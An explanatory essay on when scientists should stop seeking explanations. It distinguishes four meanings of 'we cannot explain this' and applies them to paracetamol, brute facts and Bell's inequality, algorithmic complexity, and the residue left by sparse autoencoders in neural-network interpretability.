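# When to Stop Seeking an Explanation: Conceding to the Black Box in Science and in Interpretability Research

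## What does it mean to leave something unexplained?

Conceding to the black box means deciding to leave part of a phenomenon unexplained and to work with what one can observe from outside. Doctors prescribe drugs whose action nobody fully understands, and engineers replace faulty units without opening them. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and much image recognition, face the same choice. Unusually, they can inspect every part of the program and still cannot explain how it does most of what it does. In each case someone has to judge whether it makes sense to keep looking for an explanation, and people who say "we cannot explain this" may mean different things.

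### Explanation, mechanism and residue

An explanation is an account of why or how something happens. In biology, medicine and engineering, it usually describes a mechanism. Philosophers of science broadly agree on a minimal definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, for example, visible and ultraviolet light from the sun passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, which slows the escape of heat. Anyone who knows these parts and what each does can also predict whether the temperature will rise or fall if the amount of gas increases.

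Most explanations cover less than that. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) lowers fever and relieves pain. Chemists first made it in 1878 and doctors first used it in 1887, according to *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (2024), a review of what drug developers know about how treatments work. Pharmacologists widely accept that it lowers fever by blocking an enzyme in the brain that makes prostaglandins, substances that help to raise body temperature. They have no widely accepted mechanism for its effect on pain. They once proposed that the drug acted on COX-3, a special form of the enzyme, but later studies largely failed to confirm that this form matters in humans, according to *Paracetamol*, a 2026 history of the drug. Newer work points to several interlinked routes in the brain and spinal cord. In one of them, the liver turns the drug into a second compound, the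 nervous system turns that into AM404, and AM404 acts on a receptor involved in pain. Serotonin also seems to play a part. The 2025 review *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management* covers this evidence and still treats the exact mechanism as debated.

The residue of a phenomenon is the part that the best available explanation does not account for. For paracetamol, the residue is much of the pain relief. We can be quite sure that a treatment works and still have a residue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. A residue can also shrink if the phenomenon turns out to be smaller than we thought. The history of paracetamol describes its painkilling properties as only "supposedly well-established", and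 if the drug relieves less pain than doctors assume, there is less to explain.

The size of a residue depends on the standard of explanation. The package insert for paracetamol lists the mechanism of both effects as not established, while the 2025 review treats the effect on fever as explained. Philosophers disagree about standards too. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore considers the model a mere sketch of a mechanism. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation, or at least does not harm it. Anyone who reports a residue should therefore state the question they are asking.

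### The black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner workings they do not understand. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) traces the term to radar work in the Second World War, when it meant a circuit that people could use without understanding its layout. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* follows the concept from electronic engineers to the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied control and feedback in machines and living things. The cyberneticians extended the concept as far as the human brain.

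One of them, W. Ross Ashby, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the problem. He imagines an engineer with a sealed box who applies any voltages or shocks he likes to its input terminals, observes the output, and deduces what he can about the contents. Ashby writes that the problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. He also asked which properties of a box's contents an experimenter can discover and which are "fundamentally not discoverable". Some can't be determined from behaviour alone, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

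In this report, a system counts as a black box if people do not understand how its parts produce its behaviour, even if they have access to every part.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We cannot explain this" can carry any of four claims:

- (a) there is no explanation;
- (b) there is one, but no human could find or grasp it;
- (c) present methods will not find it;
- (d) looking further is not worth the cost.

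In the case of paracetamol, someone who held (a) would maintain that the drug relieves pain and that nothing in the molecule or the body makes it do so. Philosophers call this a brute fact. Establishing it would take a well-supported theory of the body that left no room for a mechanism, and a century of failed hypotheses would not be enough. Pharmacologists have already found some plausible steps in how the drug works, which suggests that there is a mechanism.

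Claim (b), that the explanation is beyond human reach, is about people as much as about the drug. We might support it by showing that the relief depends on thousands of small interactions that no shorter description captures, so that an explanation exists but nobody could understand it. Or we might show that the decisive events leave no trace that any instrument could record, so that nobody could find the explanation. Nobody seems to have shown either for paracetamol.

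To support (c), a pharmacologist would show why each available method falls short. She might argue that the important reactions happen in the brain and that no current technique can follow them in a living patient. Even if her argument is sound now, a new technique that could follow them would make (c) false without any change in the drug or in human intelligence.

For (d), the relevant evidence is what further studies would cost, what else the same people could work on, and what use anyone would have for the answer. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* notes that the precise mechanism of many drugs is unknown, and infers that knowing it is desirable but not necessary for an effective treatment. But a known mechanism might lead chemists to a painkiller that is less dangerous in overdose. A hospital and a drug company can weigh these considerations differently without either being wrong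 about pharmacology.

This makes (d) a decision, while (a), (b) and (c) are claims about whether an explanation is available. A doctor who prescribes paracetamol without looking into its mechanism has decided that the search is not worth her time. She need not believe that the mechanism is missing, too hard for human beings to understand, or beyond today's methods, and she may even expect someone to publish it next year. Accepting (c) does not settle the decision either, because the failure of present methods can be a reason to build better ones.

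Mixing up these claims does harm because some apply more widely than others. A research group that runs out of money can justifiably claim (d). If it claims (b) instead, it discourages other groups that still have money.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. With inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25, the activation is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer's activations serving as inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the answer. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every input.

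A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, turns text into lists of numbers and calculates which word is likely to come next. It can have billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers instead start with random values and give the model a snippet of text whose next word they know. The model predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. Researchers repeat this prediction and adjustment trillions of times in a process called training.

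Developers design the training process, not the abilities that come out of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field's unsolved problems, that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities either. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard and one of the review's co-authors, compares the work to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

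A researcher who has a network's files can print out any weight and record any activation, which Quanta Magazine likens to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. But a weight of −0.25 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the other weights that feed into the same calculation and on those that come after it. A person could do the whole calculation on paper, get the same word the model would have produced, and still learn nothing about how the model distinguishes a question from a command.

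Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely. We can't reliably infer a network's mechanisms from its good performance, because networks often solve tasks differently from people. For example, image models tend to recognise an elephant more by the texture of its skin than by its shape.

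### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is already hard because many neurons, the obvious parts to choose, respond to several different things, so no one label fits them.

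Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, such as positive sentiment or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some researchers also use the word for whatever inside the network represents that property, an ambiguity that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want to clear up in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Many in the field suspect that features lie "in superposition", meaning that each one corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, or geometrically, a direction. On this view, the directions overlap slightly, which leaves room for more features than there are neurons.

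A circuit is a set of connected network components that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour, such as retrieving a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. To test this hypothesis, they change an activation, or replace it with one recorded on a different prompt, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Nobody has a list of a network's features in advance, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a direction. It approximates each activation of a layer (here, the values of all the layer's neurons) as a sum of a few of these features, each scaled by a strength. Training favours sums close to the original activation, and it also favours or enforces the use of few features.

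Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and its activation on some sentence is (3.8, 3.4, 2.0). The dictionary has four features, with made-up labels, and the autoencoder may use two at a time.

| Feature | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in French | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| Mention of money | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 2) |
| Inside a quotation | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
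| Computer code | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The sum is (3, 4, 2), and no other pair of features gets closer to the activation. The remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 0), is the reconstruction error. The usual way to judge its size is to square the numbers and add them. This gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for the error and 14.44 + 11.56 + 4 = 30 for the activation, so by this measure "French text about money" leaves about 3% of the activation unexplained. But the next layer of the network receives the full activation, including the error. The error may contain a feature that the dictionary lacks, many faint features, or nothing important, and we can't tell which from its size.

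Forcing the error to zero would not help much. If the autoencoder may use three features, it can match the activation exactly by setting French to 4.25, money to 2 and quotation to 1.25, even if the sentence contains no quotation. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Such choices affect how coarse or fine the features are, and researchers lack a principled basis for preferring one set to another. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

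In real networks, researchers measure the error instead of making it up, but they are in the same position as the pharmacologist. They may think that nothing lies behind the last few per cent, that something does but no human could follow it, that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for finding it, or that it isn't worth another year of their time. How hard should they try before they concede, and what grounds would justify conceding?

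## Can a fact have no explanation at all?

1000-Word Philosophy's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz’s Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2018) gives the example of a mechanic who says he can't fix a bicycle that keeps dropping its chain because there is no reason why it does so. He means that there is no cause, not just that he has failed to find one. This is claim (a). Most of us wouldn't believe him, but it is harder to say how anyone could show that he was right or wrong.

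### The principle of sufficient reason

The principle of sufficient reason, named by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), holds that every fact has an explanation. In the *Monadology* (1714), he wrote that no fact can be true without a sufficient reason why it is so and not otherwise, "although most of the time these reasons cannot be known to us". He therefore rejected claim (a) and, for most facts, accepted something close to claim (b), that the explanation exists but is beyond human reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010), Leibniz thought that the reason Caesar crossed the Rubicon lies in the complete concept of Caesar, but that only God can see it and no analysis with a finite number of steps could reach it.

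A pharmacologist who accepts the principle can be sure that paracetamol's effect on pain has an explanation, but she still doesn't know whether she can find it or whether the search is worth the money. Some philosophers treat the principle as a rule for inquiry instead of a truth about the world. On this "regulative" reading, anyone who meets a fact that seems to have no explanation must keep looking. No counterexample can refute such a rule, because nobody who follows it ever accepts that she has found one. Fatema Amijee defends a milder position, that people trying to explain things must assume the principle unless they have discovered a brute fact.

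Leibniz argued that every fact has a sufficient reason, partly from experience, since we know of many facts that have one and of none that lacks one. This is weak evidence. If there were brute facts, we would probably fail to recognise them, because a fact with no reason looks the same to us as a fact whose reason is hidden.

Leibniz also argued from a thing's requisites, the conditions it needs in order to exist. He claimed that if all of a thing's requisites are in place, the thing exists, and so the requisites together are its sufficient reason. A believer in brute facts will answer that all the requisites could be in place and the thing could still fail to exist, for no reason. Della Rocca (2023), in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, claims to support Leibniz's premise without assuming the conclusion. The argument depends on the claim that one requisite of any thing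 is that it does not fail to exist for no reason. If so, that kind of failure is impossible once all the requisites are in place. *No Easy Road To PSR* (2024) disputes this claim and concludes that the argument fails. The claim does look suspicious, since "it does not fail to exist for no reason" seems to be part of what "it exists" means, not a further condition that helps bring the thing about.

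Émilie du Châtelet gave a different argument in her 1740 physics textbook. She was certain that her room was as she had left it, because nobody had gone in since. If things could happen for no reason, the room could have turned upside down by itself, and she couldn't be certain of anything she wasn't looking at. Koons and Pruss (2020) likewise connect denying the principle of sufficient reason with radical scepticism, and they need only a version of the principle that covers basic natural facts. If brute facts have no causes, it is not obvious what would keep them rare, which is a difficulty for the reply that they are possible but rare.

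### Della Rocca's argument

The best-known modern defence of the principle of sufficient reason is *PSR* (2010), by the Yale philosopher Michael Della Rocca. He starts from arguments that nearly everyone accepts. Archimedes assumed that a balance with equal weights at equal distances stays at rest, because there is no reason for one side to sink rather than the other. If two objects have exactly the same make-up, we refuse to believe that one dissolves in water and the other doesn't. Suppose surgeons could divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that the original person is identical to only one of them, since both have an equal claim to be that person.

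Della Rocca calls these explicability arguments. Each rejects a situation because it would be inexplicable. He then asks the same question about existence, namely what makes an existing thing exist. Anyone who insists on an answer for every thing accepts the principle of sufficient reason. Someone who accepts the argument about the balance but not the one about existence has to draw a line between them. If there is no reason to draw it there, the line is itself a brute fact, and assuming a brute fact begs the question of whether there are any. In *Adventures in Rationalism*, a more informal version, Della Rocca reports that neither he nor the people he has discussed it with have found a principled line.

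*Are There Ungrounded Truths?* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, points out that his opponents can reverse the argument by starting from the conviction that some things exist for no reason and concluding that inexplicability alone is never a good reason to reject anything. An ancient example supports them. Anaximander is said to have argued that the Earth stays still because it lies at the centre of the universe and has no reason to move in one direction rather than another. His argument has the same form as Archimedes', but the Earth moves. Archimedes was right because he knew what tips a balance and knew that it was equal on both sides, while Anaximander didn't know what moves planets. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler complained about people who used the principle to declare things impossible when they simply didn't know the causes.

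This suggests a way to draw the line Della Rocca asks for. An explicability argument is good where we already know everything that could make a difference. Della Rocca could reply that such knowledge helps only if nothing ever happens without a difference to explain it. But many physicists believe that some things do happen without one. For example, two radioactive atoms can be of the same kind and in the same state, yet one decays today and the other in a thousand years. Standard quantum mechanics gives both the same chance of decaying in any given second and contains nothing that distinguishes them beforehand.

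The principle also seems to imply that nothing could have gone differently, as Peter van Inwagen and Jonathan Bennett argue. They join every truth that could have been otherwise, including who won the last election, into one enormous statement. By the principle, this statement has a reason. If the reason could have been otherwise, it is already part of the statement and has to explain itself. If it could not have been otherwise, and if reasons guarantee what they explain, then nothing in the statement could have been otherwise. The handout disputes this argument, partly because many facts together might explain the statement without any single fact doing so. Della Rocca accepts the conclusion and goes on to derive from the principle that there are no distinct things at all, and finally that the principle may undermine its own truth. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to reject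 the principle, even without knowing which step of his argument is wrong.

### Hume and Newton on where explanation ends

If we keep asking why, we either reach a fact with no explanation, reach one that explains itself, or go on asking forever. Opponents of the principle that every fact has an explanation usually consider the first outcome the least strange, and they often cite David Hume and Isaac Newton.

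In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that we can imagine a thing beginning to exist without a cause, and that this involves no contradiction. If he is right, logic alone does not rule out brute facts, but it doesn't follow that there are any. In the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he described how natural philosophers trace many different effects back to a few general causes. He thought that elasticity, gravity, cohesion and the transfer of motion by impact were probably the last such causes we would discover, and that human inquiry could not reach the "ultimate springs and principles" behind them. This is claim (b), since it concerns what people can find out. Hume was too pessimistic, because physicists later explained elasticity and cohesion by the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei.

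In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), Newton wrote that he had not yet been able to deduce the cause of gravity from the phenomena and that he feigned no hypotheses about it. He was making claim (c), that the available methods and evidence did not reveal the cause, and adding that mechanics could do without it, since it was enough that gravity exists and follows the laws he had set out. But he did not think that gravity had no cause. Twenty years earlier, in a letter to the scholar Richard Bentley, he had called it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space with nothing in between. About two hundred years after the second edition, Albert Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of space and time, though his equations in turn have no agreed explanation.

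### Van Fraassen and the quantum correlations

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, argues more directly in *The Scientific Image* (1980) against the demand that every regularity in nature have an explanation. Each explanation introduces regularities of its own, so the demand never ends. He thinks we should be prepared to say that a regularity is "merely a brute fact", which may or may not have an explanation in terms of things we can't observe. He adds that the demand would force physicists to look for hidden variables (properties of particles that quantum mechanics leaves out), and that a major school of physicists rejects these.

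In *The Charybdis of Realism*, van Fraassen (1982) describes the physics behind this, which goes back to John Bell. A source sends out pairs of particles, one to the left and one to the right, toward receivers that are far apart. Each receiver has a barrier and three settings. Whenever both receivers have the same setting, exactly one of the two particles passes. The natural explanation is a common cause, namely that the particles leave the source with opposite instructions, such as "pass at 1 and 2, stop at 3" for the left particle and the reverse for the right.

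We can test this explanation without knowing anything else about the instructions. Let p(1;3) be the probability that both particles pass when the left receiver is at setting 1 and the right one at setting 3, and define p(1;2) and p(2;3) in the same way. If both particles pass at settings 1 and 3, the left particle's instructions must be to pass at 1 and stop at 3. At setting 2 they are either to stop, in which case the pair also counts towards p(1;2), or to pass, in which case it counts towards p(2;3). It follows that

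p(1;2) + p(2;3) ≥ p(1;3).

This is a version of Bell's inequality. For certain pairs of particles, with settings at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, quantum mechanics predicts 1/8 for each probability on the left and 3/8 for the one on the right. The left side adds up to only 1/4, so no set of instructions can produce these probabilities. Alain Aspect and other experimenters have tested inequalities of this kind, and their results agree with quantum mechanics.

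The derivation assumes that the setting of one receiver does not affect what happens at the other, and that the instructions do not depend on which settings people choose. On these assumptions, van Fraassen concludes that some well-attested correlations fit no common-cause model. Physicists still reasonably expect the correlations to continue, because a well-supported theory predicts them. This bears on du Châtelet's worry, since we can apparently have good grounds for expecting something we cannot explain. A defender of the principle can still ask why a theory's past success gives us any reason to expect it to succeed in the future.

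The best reply to van Fraassen is that he has excluded only one type of explanation. Chibeni (2008), in *Explanations in Microphysics*, points to David Bohm's 1952 theory, which accounts for the correlations by adding hidden variables to quantum mechanics and allowing influences that travel faster than light. Most physicists dislike such influences because they seem to conflict with relativity, but on one version of the theory nobody could use them to send a signal. Chibeni also quotes Allen Stairs, who argues that we learn what kinds of explanation there are partly by doing science, so a philosopher can't list them all in advance. And Chibeni knows of no one who ever held the unlimited demand that van Fraassen attacks, since a theory can explain a great deal even if nobody can explain its laws.

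Bell's inequality is still much better evidence than a failed search. A physicist who has tried fifty common causes without success might find one that works on the fifty-first attempt, whereas Bell's argument covers every common cause that meets the two assumptions. It does not cover theories like Bohm's. Anyone who calls the correlations brute also has to claim that no other kind of explanation is available or acceptable.

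Van Fraassen's later argument relies on this kind of judgement. In *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and in *Quantum Mechanics* (1991) he recommends discarding some of these questions. He writes there that to call something a mystery is to demand an explanation, and that "demands need not always be met". He gives two precedents. Followers of Aristotle asked what force keeps an arrow moving after it has left the bow, and Newton asked what causes gravity. The arrow supports his case, because physicists came to believe that only changes in motion need a force. Gravity is a poor precedent, because Einstein answered the question after others had dropped it.

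### Rules and leftovers

Even people who accept brute facts want an explanation for some facts more than for others. A thousand heads in a row is exactly as likely, with a fair coin, as any other particular sequence of a thousand tosses. But only the heads would make us inspect the coin. Philosophers who study this difference between the unlikely and the surprising tend to support a restricted principle of sufficient reason, on which surprising facts have explanations and ordinary ones need not. (The no-coincidence conjecture in computer science is an attempt to make a similar idea precise for certain logic circuits.)

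Information theory can measure the difference. We can write the tosses as a string of bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Andrey Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. The length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

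A very short program can produce a string of a thousand ones by printing "1" a thousand times. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. If we find a string with a much shorter program, pure chance is a poor explanation for it.

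Many strings are partly regular. For these, it helps to use a two-part description, which consists of a rule and the data that someone who knows the rule still needs in order to rebuild the string. The total length is

length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule.

A longer rule is worth having only if it saves more bits in the data than it costs. (Surprise accounting, a method for judging explanations of neural networks, counts bits in a similar way.)

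Suppose that a string has 1,000 bits, of which 800 are ones and 200 are zeros, in no apparent order. The rule is "80% ones". An efficient code spends few bits on common symbols and more on rare ones. Here a one costs log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.322 bits, and a zero costs log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.322 bits. The average per symbol is called the entropy:

0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 0.722 bits.

The whole string then takes about 722 bits instead of 1,000, which saves 278 bits. We have to subtract the length of the rule from that saving. Stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possibilities, and the decoding instructions add a fixed number of bits.

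For most strings of this kind, we can shorten the remaining 722 bits only slightly, if at all. There are about 2⁷¹⁷ strings with exactly 800 ones, but fewer than 2⁷⁰⁷ programs are shorter than 707 bits, so those programs can produce only about one such string in a thousand.

But the string we are studying could be an exception. The pattern 11110, repeated 200 times, also has 80% ones. A researcher who noticed only the proportion would report a residue of about 722 bits, while a colleague who noticed the pattern would reduce that residue to almost nothing.

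### Chaitin's theorem

Someone can show that a residue contains more structure by producing a shorter program that prints the string when run. Could they also prove that no shorter program exists?

In the early 1970s, Chaitin showed that this is impossible beyond a certain size. For any fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a false statement, there is a number L such that nobody can use the set to prove that a particular string has complexity greater than L.

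The proof uses a program that goes through all possible proofs, one after another, until it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string. Suppose the axioms, rules and search instructions take up 10,000 bits, and L is 20,000. Writing down the number 20,000 takes 15 bits, so the whole program has about 10,015 bits. If it ever found such a proof, this 10,015-bit program would print a string that needs more than 20,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the program never finds such a proof, and because it checks every possible proof, none exists.

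Yet the same counting argument as before proves that nearly all strings of 30,000 bits have a complexity above 20,000, even though we can't prove this of any particular string. Stronger axioms may raise the limit, but every set of axioms has one. The limit may not matter for short strings, but it does for large scientific data sets, because a program that checks proofs in standard mathematics needs only a few hundred lines of code, while the residue of a large data set can run to billions of bits.

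Structure in the residue is therefore easier to establish than its absence. Finding a shorter description proves that the residue has structure, but someone who searches without finding one, however long and cleverly, can't then prove that it has none unless the residue is small.

### Descriptions and explanations in science

The theorem is about what people can prove from fixed axioms about particular strings, so it does not show that science will always leave something unexplained. Empirical scientists rarely prove anything in this sense. They accept that all copper conducts electricity on evidence that falls short of proof, and they can accept that a residue is noise in the same way. The theorem also does not make it any more likely that a given residue has no structure.

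A short description is also not always an explanation. The rule "80% ones" saves 278 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule, but it does not explain why there are so many ones. The coin may be bent, or somebody may have removed some of the zeros. Newton's law of gravity let astronomers replace long tables of planetary positions with a formula and a few starting values, but Newton did not think he had explained gravity.

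Conversely, a string can have an explanation without having a short description. Each toss of an ordinary coin lands as it does because of the force of the thumb, the height of the hand and the movement of the air. An explanation of a thousand tosses would have to include these details for each one, so it would probably be much longer than the list of results. So even if we somehow knew that the 722 bits had no shorter description, we couldn't conclude that they were brute facts. If the bits came from radioactive decays, a physicist who accepts standard quantum mechanics would say nothing determined the individual results, whereas a follower of Bohm would say hidden variables did. They could agree about the length of the shortest program and still disagree about claim (a).

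The best evidence that a string has no hidden structure usually comes from knowing how it was produced. If we have watched a person toss a fair coin 1,000 times, the counting argument gives odds of more than 1,000 to 1 against a description that saves more than ten bits, and we don't need to examine the string. We seldom know the source of a residue in nature so well, so we have to judge by the string itself. But a computer can turn a starting number of about a hundred bits into a million bits that pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. A researcher who saw only the output would probably call it noise, even though a short program produced it.

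## Is it a good reason to give up that a problem looks unsolvable?

A problem can look hopeless and still have a solution, just as a short program can produce output that looks like noise. Several eminent people have declared a question beyond the reach of science before anyone had worked on it for long. Two of the best known, Auguste Comte on the stars and Niels Bohr on life, turned out to be wrong. A third, Emil du Bois-Reymond, said it of consciousness, and that question is still open. All three gave reasons, each flawed in a different way.

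### Comte and the stars

Comte, a French philosopher who wanted to free science from theology and metaphysics, set limits for astronomy in the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (1835). He argued that we can perceive the heavens only by sight, so a blind species could have no astronomy, however intelligent it was. He thought we can work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of heavenly bodies by looking, but could never study their chemical composition "par aucun moyen" (by any means). He said the same about the gases around them. English versions usually translate his word *astres* as "stars", but it also includes the planets.

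Comte himself warned that anyone who tries to fix the exact limits of knowledge will almost inevitably put them too near or too far. People who know no mathematics, he wrote, can't see how anyone could measure the distance to a planet, and people who know a little accept the distance but deny that anyone could weigh the planet. He therefore proposed a rule for questions about the heavens. We should expect an answer sooner or later if the question depends only on visual observation, drop the question if it clearly needs some other kind of investigation, and suspend judgement if we can't tell. The rule had some success. Comte expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars before long, and Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838.

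Comte put the chemistry of the stars among the questions to drop, presumably because chemists of his day identified a substance by testing a sample in a laboratory. But evidence against him was already in print, as the astronomer John Hearnshaw recounts in *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (2010). In 1814 and 1823 Joseph Fraunhofer had split the light of the sun and a few bright stars into its colours and studied the dark lines that cross them. He found that the lines differ between Sirius and Betelgeuse, though nobody knew what the lines meant. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff noticed that two of the sun's dark lines lie exactly where glowing sodium gives off bright ones in the laboratory, and he inferred that the sun contains sodium. By 1861 he had added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had published descriptions of some 50 stellar spectra and reported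 nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them by mistake.

Astronomers also needed atomic theory and better instruments to measure how much of each element a star contains, and Hearnshaw dates these measurements to about a century after Comte's book. If Comte had claimed only (c), that present methods would not find the answer, he would have been right for 24 years about which elements are in the sun, and for much longer about their amounts.

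Comte was nearly right that we learn about stars only from their light. *Auguste Comte*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, points out that even spectroscopy is a kind of visual observation. But Comte assumed that he already knew everything light could reveal, when by his own rule he should have suspended judgement.

### Bohr and life

The physicist Niels Bohr had good reason to think that a science can advance by dropping a question. According to nineteenth-century physics, an electron circling an atomic nucleus should lose energy and fall into it. In 1913 Bohr avoided this problem by postulating that an atom can have only certain energies, which depend on a constant of nature called the quantum of action. He could not derive the postulate from the older mechanics, and physicists eventually stopped asking for a derivation.

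In August 1932 Bohr suggested to a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen that biologists do something similar, in a lecture he published as *Light and Life* (1933). *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* summarises his view as being that biology should start from life as an elementary fact. In a version from a later book, which Keith quotes in *life is like the quantum of action*, Bohr describes the quantum of action as something "for which an explanation is neither possible nor required" and gives life the same standing in biology. This comes close to claim (a), that there is no explanation, at least if an explanation has to come from physics and chemistry.

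Besides drawing the analogy, Bohr argued that explaining an organism atom by atom would require finding out what its individual atoms are doing, and that measurements that fine would kill it. The final details of how an organism works could therefore always stay hidden. Thirty years later, in a lecture quoted in *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025), he remembered the proposal as a milder one, that life "might be taken as a basic fact".

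The lecture helped to draw a young physicist, Max Delbrück, into biology, where he hoped to find phenomena as paradoxical as those of quantum physics. *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball* reports that he found none and came to accept that living systems follow the laws of physics and chemistry. His view was already changing in 1937, when he wrote a memorandum that he later printed with his Nobel lecture, *A Physicist's Renewed Look at Biology* (Delbrück, 1969). It discussed Wendell Stanley's recent crystallisation of the tobacco mosaic virus. The crystals kept indefinitely and stayed infectious. Delbrück concluded that viruses are molecules and that their replication is "a particular trick of organic chemistry". In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, whose two strands can each serve as a pattern for a new partner. In 1969 Delbrück said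 of heredity that "this riddle of life has been solved".

Bohr may have been right that nobody can follow every atom in a living cell, but biologists could learn what living cells do without this. All copies of a gene have essentially the same structure, so they could extract DNA from vast numbers of dead cells and study it by photographing it with X-rays. Bohr had asked for an explanation so detailed that only an impossible experiment could supply it. But he stated his argument clearly enough for others to look for the flaw, and one of the people he inspired helped to refute him.

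### Du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert

On 14 August 1872, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave a speech on the limits of science, reprinted as *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, to a meeting of German scientists and doctors in Leipzig. He borrowed the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of a mind that knows the position and motion of every atom. He argued that if we knew a muscle or a gland in this way, we would understand contraction and secretion as well as we understand the orbits of the planets, even though both were "hopelessly obscure" at the time.

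Suppose we knew a brain in this way. We could say which atoms move when someone hears music or feels pain, but we would find only matter in motion, which wouldn't explain why anyone feels anything. Even a complete physiology would leave consciousness unexplained. About most riddles, he concluded, a scientist can say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and hope to find out. About what matter and force are, and how they are able to think, he must say *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". (The English translation of 1874 has "how they are to be conceived", which loses the point about thinking.) He still wanted scientists to keep working, and the historian John Theodore Merz (1906) sums up his teaching in four Latin words that mean "we do not know, we shall not know, let us doubt, let us work".

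Unlike Comte, Du Bois-Reymond claimed that even perfect data would not help. But his argument also depended on what he could conceive, since he called it "utterly inconceivable" that consciousness should result from atoms acting together. A critic can answer that someone who knew every atom in a bacterium but had no idea of a genetic code would also see only matter in motion. His best defence is that growth and replication are arrangements and movements of matter, so a full account of the movements leaves nothing out, whereas pain does not seem to be a movement. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference is real. Biologists have since explained how muscles contract, as he expected, but there is still no agreed explanation of how brain activity gives rise to feeling.

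The botanist Carl Nägeli replied in 1877, "We know and we shall know", which the socialist writer Joseph Dietzgen quoted the following year. The mathematician David Hilbert gave the more famous reply in a speech in Königsberg in September 1930, when he rejected the "foolish ignorabimus" and proposed the motto "We must know, we shall know". He cited Comte, who had tried to name a problem that science could certainly never solve. Hilbert thought Comte had failed because there are no unsolvable problems.

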